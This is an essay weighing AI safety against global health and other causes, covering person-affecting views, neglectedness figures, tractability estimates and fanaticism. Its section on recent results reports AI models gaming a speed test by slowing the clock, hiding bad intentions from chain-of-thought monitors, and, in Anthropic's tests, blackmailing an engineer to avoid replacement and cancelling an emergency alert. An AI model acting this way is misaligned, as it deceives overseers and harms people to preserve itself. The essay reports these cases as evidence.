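Counting lives treats the death of a small child and the death of a pensioner as equally bad. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who might otherwise live another 60 years, whereas people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If we count years of life instead, $1 billion of health spending saves 12 million years, extinction today would destroy 320 billion, and the break-even cut in risk rises from 0.0025 to about 0.0038 percentage points.

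The date of the catastrophe matters more. If it is equally likely to happen in any year of the next century, someone with 40 years left will probably die of something else first, and loses only eight years on average. The break-even cut then rises to 0.019 percentage points, more than seven times the original figure. This makes no practical difference to a longtermist, because nearly all the loss they count is in later lives. But for people who care only about those alive now, forecasts of when AI might become dangerous can affect the ranking as much as forecasts of whether it will.

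AI risk's lead over global health in the rubric scores also shrinks if only present people count. With Ben's later figures, AI risk scored 26 points and global health 20. If only present people count and the catastrophe comes early, removing a 10% risk saves 32 billion life-years over a century, or 320 million a year. This lowers AI's scale score from 16 to 13 and its total to 23, three points ahead of global health. If the catastrophe could come at any time in the century, AI's total falls to about 21.6 and its lead to less than two points.

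These totals correspond to about $31 and $156 of AI spending for each year of life saved. Global health's 20 points assume that a healthy year costs $1,000, but if GiveWell's charities save a life for $5,000 and each life saved adds 60 years, they save a year for about $83. That is better than AI work if the catastrophe could come at any time in the century ($156), and worse if it comes soon ($31). However, this compares the best health programmes with average AI work, and a donor who chose AI projects as carefully might also do better than average.

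### Defending AI work without longtermism

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, so a person who never comes to exist loses nothing. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, notes that the usual case for preventing extinction relies on the total view, so most of that case no longer holds for anyone who rejects that view. But extinction in 2018 would have caused 7.6 billion premature deaths, and Lewis argues that even fairly small reductions in its likelihood could be highly cost-effective.

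In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that longtermism rarely changes what people should do. He cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. If that is right, misaligned AI could kill people who are now middle-aged, so people can care about the risk without a theory about distant descendants.

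Alexander constructed a case in which the two outlooks disagree. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores the future, while a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander thought real choices were seldom so close. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through GiveWell-style charities. At that rate, $1 billion would break even if it cut the risk by 0.0033 percentage points, which is close to the figure above. He then said that $30 million could probably buy much more than a one-in-a-million reduction. His argument depends most on this claim about tractability,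 but he gave no evidence for it.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, describes himself as highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and not really a longtermist. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, he argues that two factual claims are enough to justify most of effective altruism's priorities: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction in his lifetime, and biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI is 10–20%. Like Alexander, he cares about the collapse of civilisation as well as literal extinction. This makes his thresholds easier to meet, since some people would probably survive almost any disaster.

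Nanda's thresholds concern how likely the catastrophes are, so comparing AI safety with other causes also requires an assumption about tractability. A 40-year career at the rubric's rate of $100,000 a year is equivalent to $4 million, which would save 800 lives at $5,000 each. To save as many people now alive in expectation, a career in AI safety must cut extinction risk by one in ten million. If 10,000 such careers together removed a tenth of a 1% risk, each would achieve this on average. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide now work on reducing the risks from AI. So at Nanda's minimum of 1%, AI safety beats malaria prevention if a field of roughly that size can remove more than a tenth of the risk. At his own estimate of 10–20%, removing one hundredth would be enough.

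He also concedes that someone could accept his two claims and still think that global poverty, factory farming or climate change is a bigger problem than AI risk. A high probability of disaster therefore makes AI risk important but doesn't determine how it ranks against other problems.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, reaches a similar position in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He thinks the risks from advanced AI are large and neglected enough to deserve attention even if estimates of how many people they affect were much lower. He is less convinced that anyone should work on these risks if they were very small. He also has mixed feelings about whether creating a good life is as valuable as preventing an early death. The break-even table supports his distinction between large and small risks, because the weight given to future people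 changes the ranking only when the expected reduction in risk is small.

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), Eli Lifland challenged these essays, arguing that ranking existential risk above near-term work may well require concern for people who don't exist yet. A commenter on the post gave diminishing returns as one reason. The first $1 billion spent on existential risk may be very cost-effective, but the commenter expected total spending over the next few decades to reach tens or even hundreds of billions, with returns 10 to 100 times lower for the later money. If the first billion cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000, a later billion that achieves a hundredth as much cuts it by 1 in 100,000. That is too little for someone who counts only the living, but ample for someone who values the future at ten times the present. The commenter thought that putting existential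 risk first probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present or more. That is a serious commitment to the future, but far weaker than giving 100 trillion future lives full weight.

William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, called the agreement between people with short and long time horizons fragile. It could break down as the field gets more money, or if AI progress slows and the danger becomes more distant. He added that people who care only about the present might decide to speed AI up, because safe AI could bring them enormous benefits. For example, if delaying AI-designed medicines by a year led to 40 million deaths, anyone who counted only present people should reject the delay unless it cut extinction risk by at least half a percentage point. A longtermist would accept it for a far smaller reduction. The two might therefore disagree sharply about slowing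 AI development even if they agreed about funding safety research.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* is the most detailed defence of catastrophe prevention that does not rely on longtermism. They argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter at all. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to transport and environmental rules.

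Their analysis covers global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They rely mainly on Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. The world's population should stay below nine billion until 2035, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. The average American's risk over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

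Shulman and Thornley then propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make the second figure plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that reflects our uncertainty about the real one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they are judging the whole programme without having measured the effect of any part of it.

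To put a price on lives, agencies look at what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. That is the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, and the low end of its range is about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley start with the low one:

0.1 percentage points × 5/9 × 330 million Americans ≈ 181,500 lives

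181,500 lives × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at once and that the benefits arrive only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance they cite, reduces the benefits from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

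That is a strong case for the programme as American policy, but it does not put the programme above global health. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at about $80,000 each, and a cut of 0.5 points lowers the cost to $16,000 each. Both figures are low for a government that will pay millions of dollars to save one of its own citizens. But GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, so a donor who values all living people equally would save between 3 and 16 times as many lives per dollar by giving to them, at least until their best opportunities ran out.

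The result is also weak evidence about AI in particular. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. Most of the rest goes on preventing pandemics, and they argue that pandemics no worse than COVID-19 would be enough to justify that part. At $5,000 per life, $10 billion would save two million people. To match that, AI work has to reduce the chance of an event that kills five billion by 0.04 percentage points. Ord's estimate of 10% per century implies a risk of about 1% this decade, so the money would have to remove about 4% of that risk. Someone who finds that believable can rank AI safety above malaria prevention without counting future people.

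Counting only people alive today also changes how catastrophes compare with each other. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% and from nuclear war at 0.1%, which makes AI 100 times as large a problem for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival. But a full-scale nuclear war is much more likely than one that ends civilisation for good. If such a war has a 5% chance of happening and would kill five billion people, its expected toll is 250 million, against 800 million for a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. AI's lead in scale then shrinks from a factor of 100 to about three, or from four points to one. Much of the nuclear toll comes from estimates of famine caused by smoke blocking sunlight, which some researchers dispute, so the gap could be wider.

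Shulman and Thornley think that a government with longtermist values would reduce existential risk only slightly more than one guided by cost-benefit analysis. In their view, the most promising measures pass a cost-benefit test, and later measures achieve less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. In one of their examples, a pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

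The main exception is spending that helps future people but hardly anyone alive today, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Cost-benefit analysis can include even these if citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds, and $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. On this account, longtermist values greatly change estimates of scale but have a fairly small effect on what a government should do next.

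### Animals, risk aversion and adjustable models

Giving weight to animals adds a third contender, campaigns against cages, and leaves the comparison between AI and malaria unchanged. Suppose $1 billion spent on these campaigns spares hens a billion years of confinement. The campaigns then match the health charities' 12 million years of human life if sparing a hen one year is worth 1.2% of a healthy human year. If we leave out future people, and the same money spent on AI safety cuts the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 1,000, it saves 320 million years of human life, and the campaigns match it only at a weight of 32%. If it cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, a weight of 0.32% is enough. The weight at which the campaigns overtake AI safety therefore depends on how much the money reduces the risk, which is a factual matter.

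Attitudes to risk can change the ranking even among people who agree about whose lives count. A donor who cuts extinction risk by 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives, although the expected benefit is eight million present lives. If the donor values the square root of the number of lives saved, saving four times as many people is only twice as good. The health charities, which save 200,000 lives, then score √200,000, or about 447. AI safety scores one thousandth of √8,000,000,000, or about 89, which is a fifth as much, even though it saves 40 times as many lives in expectation.

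Another kind of risk aversion has the opposite effect. Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcomes for the world will give extra weight to extinction. If deaths from extinction count double, the expected benefit of AI safety rises from 8 million lives to the equivalent of 16 million. To predict how risk aversion will change a ranking, we therefore need to know whether the ranker fears wasting their own money or fears that the world will end.

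Alongside its 2016 scores, 80,000 Hours offered a quiz that let users vary the assumptions behind its ranking of ten problems. AI risk led health in the developing world by a factor of more than 1,000, so users needed changes worth more than six points to reverse the order. Counting only present people takes three points from AI risk if the work lasts a century, which would not be enough on its own.

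Rethink Priorities has also built a cross-cause model for comparing projects under different assumptions and studied the effects of risk aversion. More recently, it has worked on some of the inputs to such comparisons. In 2025 it developed a Digital Consciousness Model, which combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally, and estimated how many digital minds there could be by 2050. Such work can narrow factual disagreement about digital minds, but users still have to choose how much those minds should count.

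80,000 Hours has described how its list would change if it gave up some of its views. It names four controversial ones: that AI more capable than people could arrive soon and transform the world, that existential and catastrophic risks deserve priority because of their extreme scale, that all future generations matter, and that people should be open to work whose effects are very uncertain. Without any of the four, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. If animals did not count either, global health might come first. But 80,000 Hours thinks AI and biological risks would plausibly remain at the top for someone who cares about neither future generations nor animals but still expects transformative AI as soon as 2030, because these risks threaten people alive today.

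The last two cases include the same views about future people and animals, and a large part of the difference between them is a forecast about AI. But they also differ on the other views, so we can't attribute the whole change to that forecast. Changing one view at a time would show how much each contributes, but 80,000 Hours has not published such a breakdown.

### Whether people's values predict their rankings

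If AI's rank mostly reflected values, people who rank it highly should hold different values from people who do not. The best evidence comes from Rethink Priorities' survey of the effective altruism community, whose latest wave had about 1,850 respondents. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* that around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly. AI was the top priority for 35%, and global health for 30%.

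The survey also asked whether people agreed that effects on the very distant future matter most for anyone trying to do good. Answers were polarised, and those who agreed tended to rate AI risks higher. So did people who accepted risk neutrality, who were comfortable with unlikely but high-impact projects, or who expected most of the future's value to come from digital minds. Pedersen and Moss describe these associations as moderate. People who agreed with these four ideas also tended to rate global health and climate change lower.

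This fits the critics' interpretation, but other results fit it less well. Ballan notes in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security had little relationship with any of these ideas. If concern for future generations were the main reason to prioritise a threat to humanity, it should predict support for those causes too. People who disagreed that the community should defer to mainstream experts also tended to rate AI higher, and that view concerns whom to believe rather than whose welfare matters. Between 2022 and 2024, support for AI work rose while average agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

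A reader of the survey asked whether people might prioritise AI simply because they expect it to be dangerous within ten years. Moss agreed that people can favour such causes for reasons other than longtermism, including different beliefs about evidence and approaches to decisions under uncertainty. But he pointed out that people who gave AI higher ratings allocated almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. However, the survey labelled that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone worried only about people alive today could also have allocated resources to it.

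Even a strong correlation would not show whether longtermist values lead people to prioritise AI or the reverse. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will soon shape the whole future may then agree that our effects on the future matter most, because they now believe we can have such effects. Membership of the effective altruism community may also influence both values and priorities. Respondents' self-reported engagement with effective altruism was the strongest predictor of their priorities. Highly engaged people allocated 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged.

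Some people change their priorities after they join the movement. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series cause prioritization*, 42% said they had changed their main cause, and 54% of those had moved towards the long-term future and existential risks. They may have encountered new moral arguments, new evidence about AI, or friends who already worked on it. People also seem to differ in whether the principles or a cause came first. In another wave, described in *EA Survey cause prioritization*, respondents said the movement's abstract principles had mattered more than its specific causes in drawing them in. Yet almost a third thought they probably would not have joined unless the community had been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most.

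An experiment can separate these influences better than a survey of people who have already made up their minds. Shulman and Thornley cite a study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of participants judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they added a factual assumption, that future life would be much better than life today. The participants did not rank causes, but a similar experiment could ask people to divide money between AI safety and malaria prevention after reading either a moral argument about future people or a forecast about AI.

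## Asking whether evidence about tractability could move AI risk

If a ranking responds to evidence, AI risk's place in it should change when the facts about AI risk change. In 2017, 80,000 Hours put spending on AI safety at $10 million a year and guessed that doubling it would remove about 1% of the risk. Spending has since grown more than a hundredfold, which gives us a rough natural test of whether anything besides scale affects AI's place.

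### How much the field has grown

Wiblin estimated that the world would spend $9 million on AI safety in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015, and that fewer than 100 people worked on it. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the 2022 version of the 80,000 Hours profile, Hilton estimated that spending reached around $50 million in 2020 and that about 300 people were then working directly on the problem. 80,000 Hours now estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, based on a 2025 count of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers. It puts annual spending at $1 billion, which it calls an upper estimate.

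Most of this growth is recent, as figures for individual funders show. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that channels donations to projects, lists 13 funders. Their grants total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The list also leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work.

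| Year | Annual spending | Points for money | Staff | Points for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3 million | 9.0 | – | – |
| 2017 | $9 million | 8.1 | under 100 | over 8 |
| 2020 (money), 2022 (staff) | $50 million | 6.6 | 300 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | $570 million | 4.5 | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| 2026, expected | $1.85 billion | 3.5 | – | – |

When money and staff give different neglectedness scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because it reflects where most of the resources are. AI risk's score has therefore fallen from 8 to about 3.5.

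The staff figures depend heavily on who counts as working on the problem. Hilton left out people still training for the work, and his 90% confidence interval ran from 100 to 1,500 people, which corresponds to scores from 8 points down to 5.6. Funding has also grown faster than staff. It was about $90,000 per person in 2017 and about $500,000 in 2025, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same work. Wiblin already saw a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers in 2017. If that is still true, an extra dollar may buy less safety work than it used to.

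### AI kept its place but lost much of its lead

The January 2026 version of the list, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), begins with power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. A critic could see this as proof that scale dominates the ranking, since AI lost 4.5 points for neglectedness and stayed at the top.

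But the rubric predicts the same result if all three factors matter. On the 2017 figures, AI risk led global health by seven points. Losing 4.5 points leaves a lead of 2.5, and AI risk's scale score later rose from 15 to 16, which brings the lead to 3.5, a factor of about 56. 80,000 Hours now says that work on AI risks is plausibly 100 times as impactful as work on the best global health interventions, whereas its 2016 scores implied a factor of more than 1,000. The new figure is a round number in a popular guide, but it suggests that AI's advantage has shrunk roughly as much as we would expect from the growth in funding. Other causes have become less neglected too. The same guide puts philanthropic spending against factory farming at about $400 million a year, which lowers that cause's total from 22 to 19.8.

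If its other scores stayed the same, AI risk would fall to the same level as global health only once its funding reached about $100 billion a year. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in total, and models how much of that might reach AI safety. Even at the top of that range, all of the money would have to go to AI safety for the two causes to score the same.

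Higher estimates of the risk explain little of why AI has kept its place in the rankings. The extra point for scale comes from replacing Wiblin's range of 1–10% with around 10%, a figure Hilton also gives. Raising the probability to 100% would have added only three points to the 2017 score, less than the 4.5 that AI lost because of its funding.

Shorter timelines could matter more. 80,000 Hours reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn a wide range of tasks as people do, has fallen from 50 years away to five since 2020. It says AI issues now seem "even more urgent". The rubric has no factor for urgency, but timelines affect how long a doubling of effort has to last. Doubling the 2026 budget until AGI arrives would cost about $93 billion over 50 years and about $9 billion over five. If both removed the same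 share of the risk, the shorter effort would be about ten times as cost-effective, which is worth two points on the rubric. However, five years of extra work might achieve much less than 50 years would because, as Wiblin observed, the solution may require a series of insights that come one after another.

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) removed "meta" problems such as building effective altruism and global priorities research, which are closely related to the two causes that topped the 2014 list. It also merged separate categories into a more unified ranking, and 80,000 Hours broadened its coverage of issues that AGI might cause. Some of the most prominent AI problems on the list are still extremely neglected. For example, only tens of people work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power, and a field of 30 people would score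 9 for neglectedness, the same as AI safety in 2015.

Safety work also remains small compared with AI development. In 2017, the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI as on making it safe. Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in more powerful AI, several hundred times 80,000 Hours' figure of $1 billion for spending on alignment and control. Someone who thinks safety research must keep pace with AI development could reasonably say it is as neglected as ever. The rubric's neglectedness score can't reflect this view, but a scorer could account for it by lowering the solvability score or raising the scale score.

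We can learn almost nothing about tractability from the growth in funding. An increase from $10 million to $1.85 billion is about 7.5 doublings. If each sustained doubling removes 1% of the remaining risk, all of them together would remove about 7%, reducing a 10% risk to 9.3%. Hilton noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others far above 50%. Nobody could detect a fall of less than one percentage point among estimates that vary so much, especially while AI systems were changing rapidly.

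### What a dollar is supposed to achieve

Scorers can estimate the solvability of global health problems from past work on diseases such as HIV and malaria. 80,000 Hours says that scores for problems that need new techniques usually come from judgement calls, ideally based on a survey of experts. Published estimates of what AI safety work achieves per dollar are therefore one guess multiplied by another.

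Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI safety* cites estimates that range from $1.06 to $1,200 per life saved in expectation. If these are the lives of people now alive, spending $1 billion at $1,200 per life would save about 830,000 people, equivalent to cutting extinction risk by about 0.01 percentage points. At $1.06 per life, the same sum would cut the risk by nearly 12 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk on 80,000 Hours' estimate. So the lowest estimate could apply only to a small amount of spending.

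We can derive another estimate from 80,000 Hours' inputs. If $1.85 billion doubles the field's budget for a year and removes 1% of a 10% risk, it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is about 1 in 1,850 per $1 billion. The rubric's table for converting total scores into results gives almost the same answer, because it equates a score of 24 with a 0.00001% cut in existential risk per extra worker. But both calculations leave out how long the doubling has to last. The table below shows how much this matters and includes Greaves and MacAskill's cautious guess.

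| Basis of the estimate | Cut in risk from $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $1.06 per life saved | 1 in 8.5 |
| 1% of a 10% risk removed by doubling the budget for one year | 1 in 1,850 |
| The same, but the doubling must last five years | 1 in 9,250 |
| $1,200 per life saved | 1 in 9,600 |
| 1% of a 10% risk removed, but the doubling must last 50 years | 1 in 92,500 |
| 1% of a 0.1% risk removed by $1 billion (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 |

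Without the impossible first row, the estimates differ by a factor of about 54. For a donor who counts only people now alive, the break-even cut is 1 in 40,000, which falls within their range. This donor should prefer AI safety to malaria prevention if a five-year doubling is enough, and malaria prevention if it takes 50 years. For a donor who also counts 100 trillion future lives, the break-even cut is 1 in 500 million, and even the most cautious estimate is 5,000 times larger.

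### What it would take to change the order

AI risk now leads global health by about 3.5 points on the rubric. To erase that lead, evidence would have to lower the expected effect of a doubling from 1% of the risk to less than 0.02%, and few studies could justify such a large revision.

It would take much less to move AI risk below pandemics. 80,000 Hours calls loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics "nearly tied", and describes pandemic prevention as unusually solvable. For example, laboratories could look for new pathogens in wastewater, and governments could stockpile protective equipment. 80,000 Hours says progress on AI risk is much harder to recognise than progress on pandemics or global health, and that people disagree radically about what to do.

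Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics put AI about one point ahead on scale. With quality-adjusted spending of roughly $1 billion a year, pandemics score 4 for neglectedness, half a point more than AI. If the two are equally solvable, AI leads by half a point. If doubling spending on each would remove 10% of the pandemic risk but only 1% of the AI risk, pandemics lead by 1.5 points. Both leads are too small to rank the two with any confidence using the rubric, but a twofold change in either solvability estimate could reverse AI's half-point lead. Evidence about tractability could therefore plausibly move AI risk out of first place, though it is unlikely to move it below global health.

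### Recent results on both sides

80,000 Hours scores solvability by asking whether rigorous evidence supports existing solutions and whether researchers could cheaply test promising new ones. It also considers theoretical reasons to expect progress, and long shots that would solve much of the problem if they worked. For AI risk, most of the recent evidence concerns ideas that are cheap to test.

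One promising idea is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had to make a program run faster. Instead, it slowed the computer's clock by a factor of a thousand, so the program only appeared to run faster. The chain of thought suggested that the model had recognised this as cheating. Developers who read such reasoning can catch misbehaviour that an ordinary test would miss, and this is a reason for optimism about tractability.

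OpenAI also tried penalising models for bad intentions that appeared in their chains of thought. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* reports that the bad behaviour continued, but the models got better at hiding it from their visible reasoning. Monitoring can therefore stop working when developers use it to train the model.

These results show whether a method detects certain kinds of misbehaviour in particular models. To estimate from them what share of the problem doubling the funding would solve, we would need to know how much of the total risk comes from failures that monitoring could catch, whether the reasoning of more capable systems will stay readable, and how much the extra money would speed up the research.

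Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, another 2025 model, are more discouraging. Researchers gave the model emails indicating that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. According to 80,000 Hours, the model blackmailed the engineer in 90% of cases. In a more extreme scenario, where the engineer was trapped in a server room and running out of oxygen, it cancelled an alert to the emergency services in 65% of cases. Anthropic had already trained the model extensively to be honest and avoid harming people, so the results suggest that such training is unreliable under pressure.

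But researchers who can reproduce a failure can also test ways to prevent it. Suppose that a new training method reduced the blackmail rate from 90% to 9%. The chance of an AI catastrophe might fall by 90%, by 1% or not at all. Models are getting better at detecting when they are in training, so a good result might show only that a model had recognised the test. Even a reliable improvement would show only what one method achieved, and we would still have to estimate how much doubling the whole field's budget would add.

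Grant rounds provide a different kind of evidence, about whether the field can use more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for several donors, expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million. Manifund reports that the fund recommended about $63 million across 115 grants. This suggests that evaluators found many projects they thought worth funding, although a second major donor had joined the round. A smaller fund for research on corrigibility, which concerns whether AI systems accept correction or shutdown by people, was much more selective, awarding $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Both results depend on evaluators' opinions of proposals, and neither fund measured how much its grants reduced AI risk.

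### If nothing works, or the work does harm

Some researchers think technical safety work has almost no chance of succeeding in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to 80,000 Hours, they believe that AI alignment is basically impossible with current methods and that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI.

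This view might not lower AI's rank. If catastrophe is almost certain without a halt, AI's scale score would rise by two points, to 18 on an extended rubric. If doubling the effort has only a 0.1% chance of securing a lasting halt, solvability would fall from 4 to 2. The total would stay the same, but the money should go to campaigns and diplomacy instead of technical research. AI risk would drop out of the ranking only for someone who thought a halt was hopeless too.

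80,000 Hours replies to pessimists that, given the stakes, they would have to think the risks are extremely hard to reduce before deciding to let them play out. This reply compares safety work with doing nothing, but a donor also has to compare it with preventing malaria or pandemics. Optimism about alignment can also weaken the case for AI work. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI will be easy to control, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. Using that figure instead of 10% takes two points off AI's scale score and leaves it 1.5 points ahead of global health. If AI companies would solve most of the problem anyway, extra work would also achieve less, and the lead could disappear.

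Safety work can also increase the risk. Wiblin warned that policy researchers could encourage an arms race by promoting the idea that AI offers a strategic advantage, or discredit the field with poor analysis. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good". It believed that publicising the risks had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation.

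Funders still disagree about which projects are harmful. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process set up a panel of nine outside organisations to advise on grants whose net benefit was in dispute. Manifund reports that the company asked the organisations to review 30–35 proposals.

Suppose the guess of 1% per doubling leaves out such harm, and some projects raise the risk as much per dollar as the others lower it. If the harmful projects receive 30% of the money, the net benefit falls to 40% of the original estimate, which lowers AI risk's score by 0.8 points. Their share would have to reach about 49% to eliminate AI risk's lead over global health. A 22% share would eliminate its half-point lead over pandemics, assuming pandemic work does no such harm.

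## Deciding whether to limit the influence of scale, and how

A ranking decided by scale may still be right. If one problem is a million times larger than another, and the two are equally tractable and neglected, an accurate method must put the larger one far ahead. Tarsney and Thomas use the term "argument from astronomical scale" for the reasoning that working on A can improve the world far more than working on B because A affects far more individuals.

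Scale estimates are also not flawed merely because they contain value judgements, since every ranking needs some. Global health ranks well only if a child in a poor country matters about as much as one of the donor's neighbours. If the child mattered a thousandth as much, saving a life through GiveWell's charities would in effect cost $5 million instead of $5,000, not much less than the $7 million or more that American agencies will spend to save a citizen. Few people distrust the case for bednets because of this. Its supporters argue for the equal weight, and longtermists can do the same for future people.

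The objection about evidence is more serious, because nobody will find out whether the future holds 10¹⁴ lives or 10⁴⁵ in time to correct a ranking. By contrast, we can look up what a field spends and at least test whether a small project works. A large enough scale estimate can also make other evidence irrelevant. For a donor who counts only people now alive, $1 billion of AI safety work breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by 1 in 40,000, but for one who gives 10⁴⁵ future lives full weight, a cut of 1 in 5 × 10³⁹ is enough. Research on tractability could change the second donor's ranking only by showing that the work does no good at all or makes things worse.

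So the dominance of scale is a problem mainly when we can't check the estimate of scale and the figures we can check make no difference to the ranking. If one disease kills a million people a year and another kills ten, scale will also dominate that comparison, but we can count the deaths.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) illustrates it with a donor who has $2,000 and a choice of two charities. One will certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other charity researches how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives to exist. Expected value theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so it favours the research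 even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Fanaticism can arise even when the number of lives is finite. Wilkinson defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Under expected value theory, any V greater than v ÷ ε is large enough. Total utilitarianism sets no limit on V, because a world can always contain more happy people.

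Arguments about extinction sometimes come close to this. Bostrom, whom Tarsney and Thomas quote, considers a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵² simulated lives. On those figures, reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation, far more than any health charity could.

Many people think a theory with such implications must be wrong. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites research in which jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

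*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to simply reject fanaticism. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and continues in this way, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night.

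A theory can respond in three ways. A timid theory rejects some exchange in the series, however much the payoff grows. A reckless theory, which is nearly what Wilkinson means by a fanatical one, accepts every exchange. A third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Each exchange could then be an improvement even though the last ticket is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas say little about the third option, but they think their arguments against the other two are a fair reason to take it more seriously.

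### What the timid have to accept

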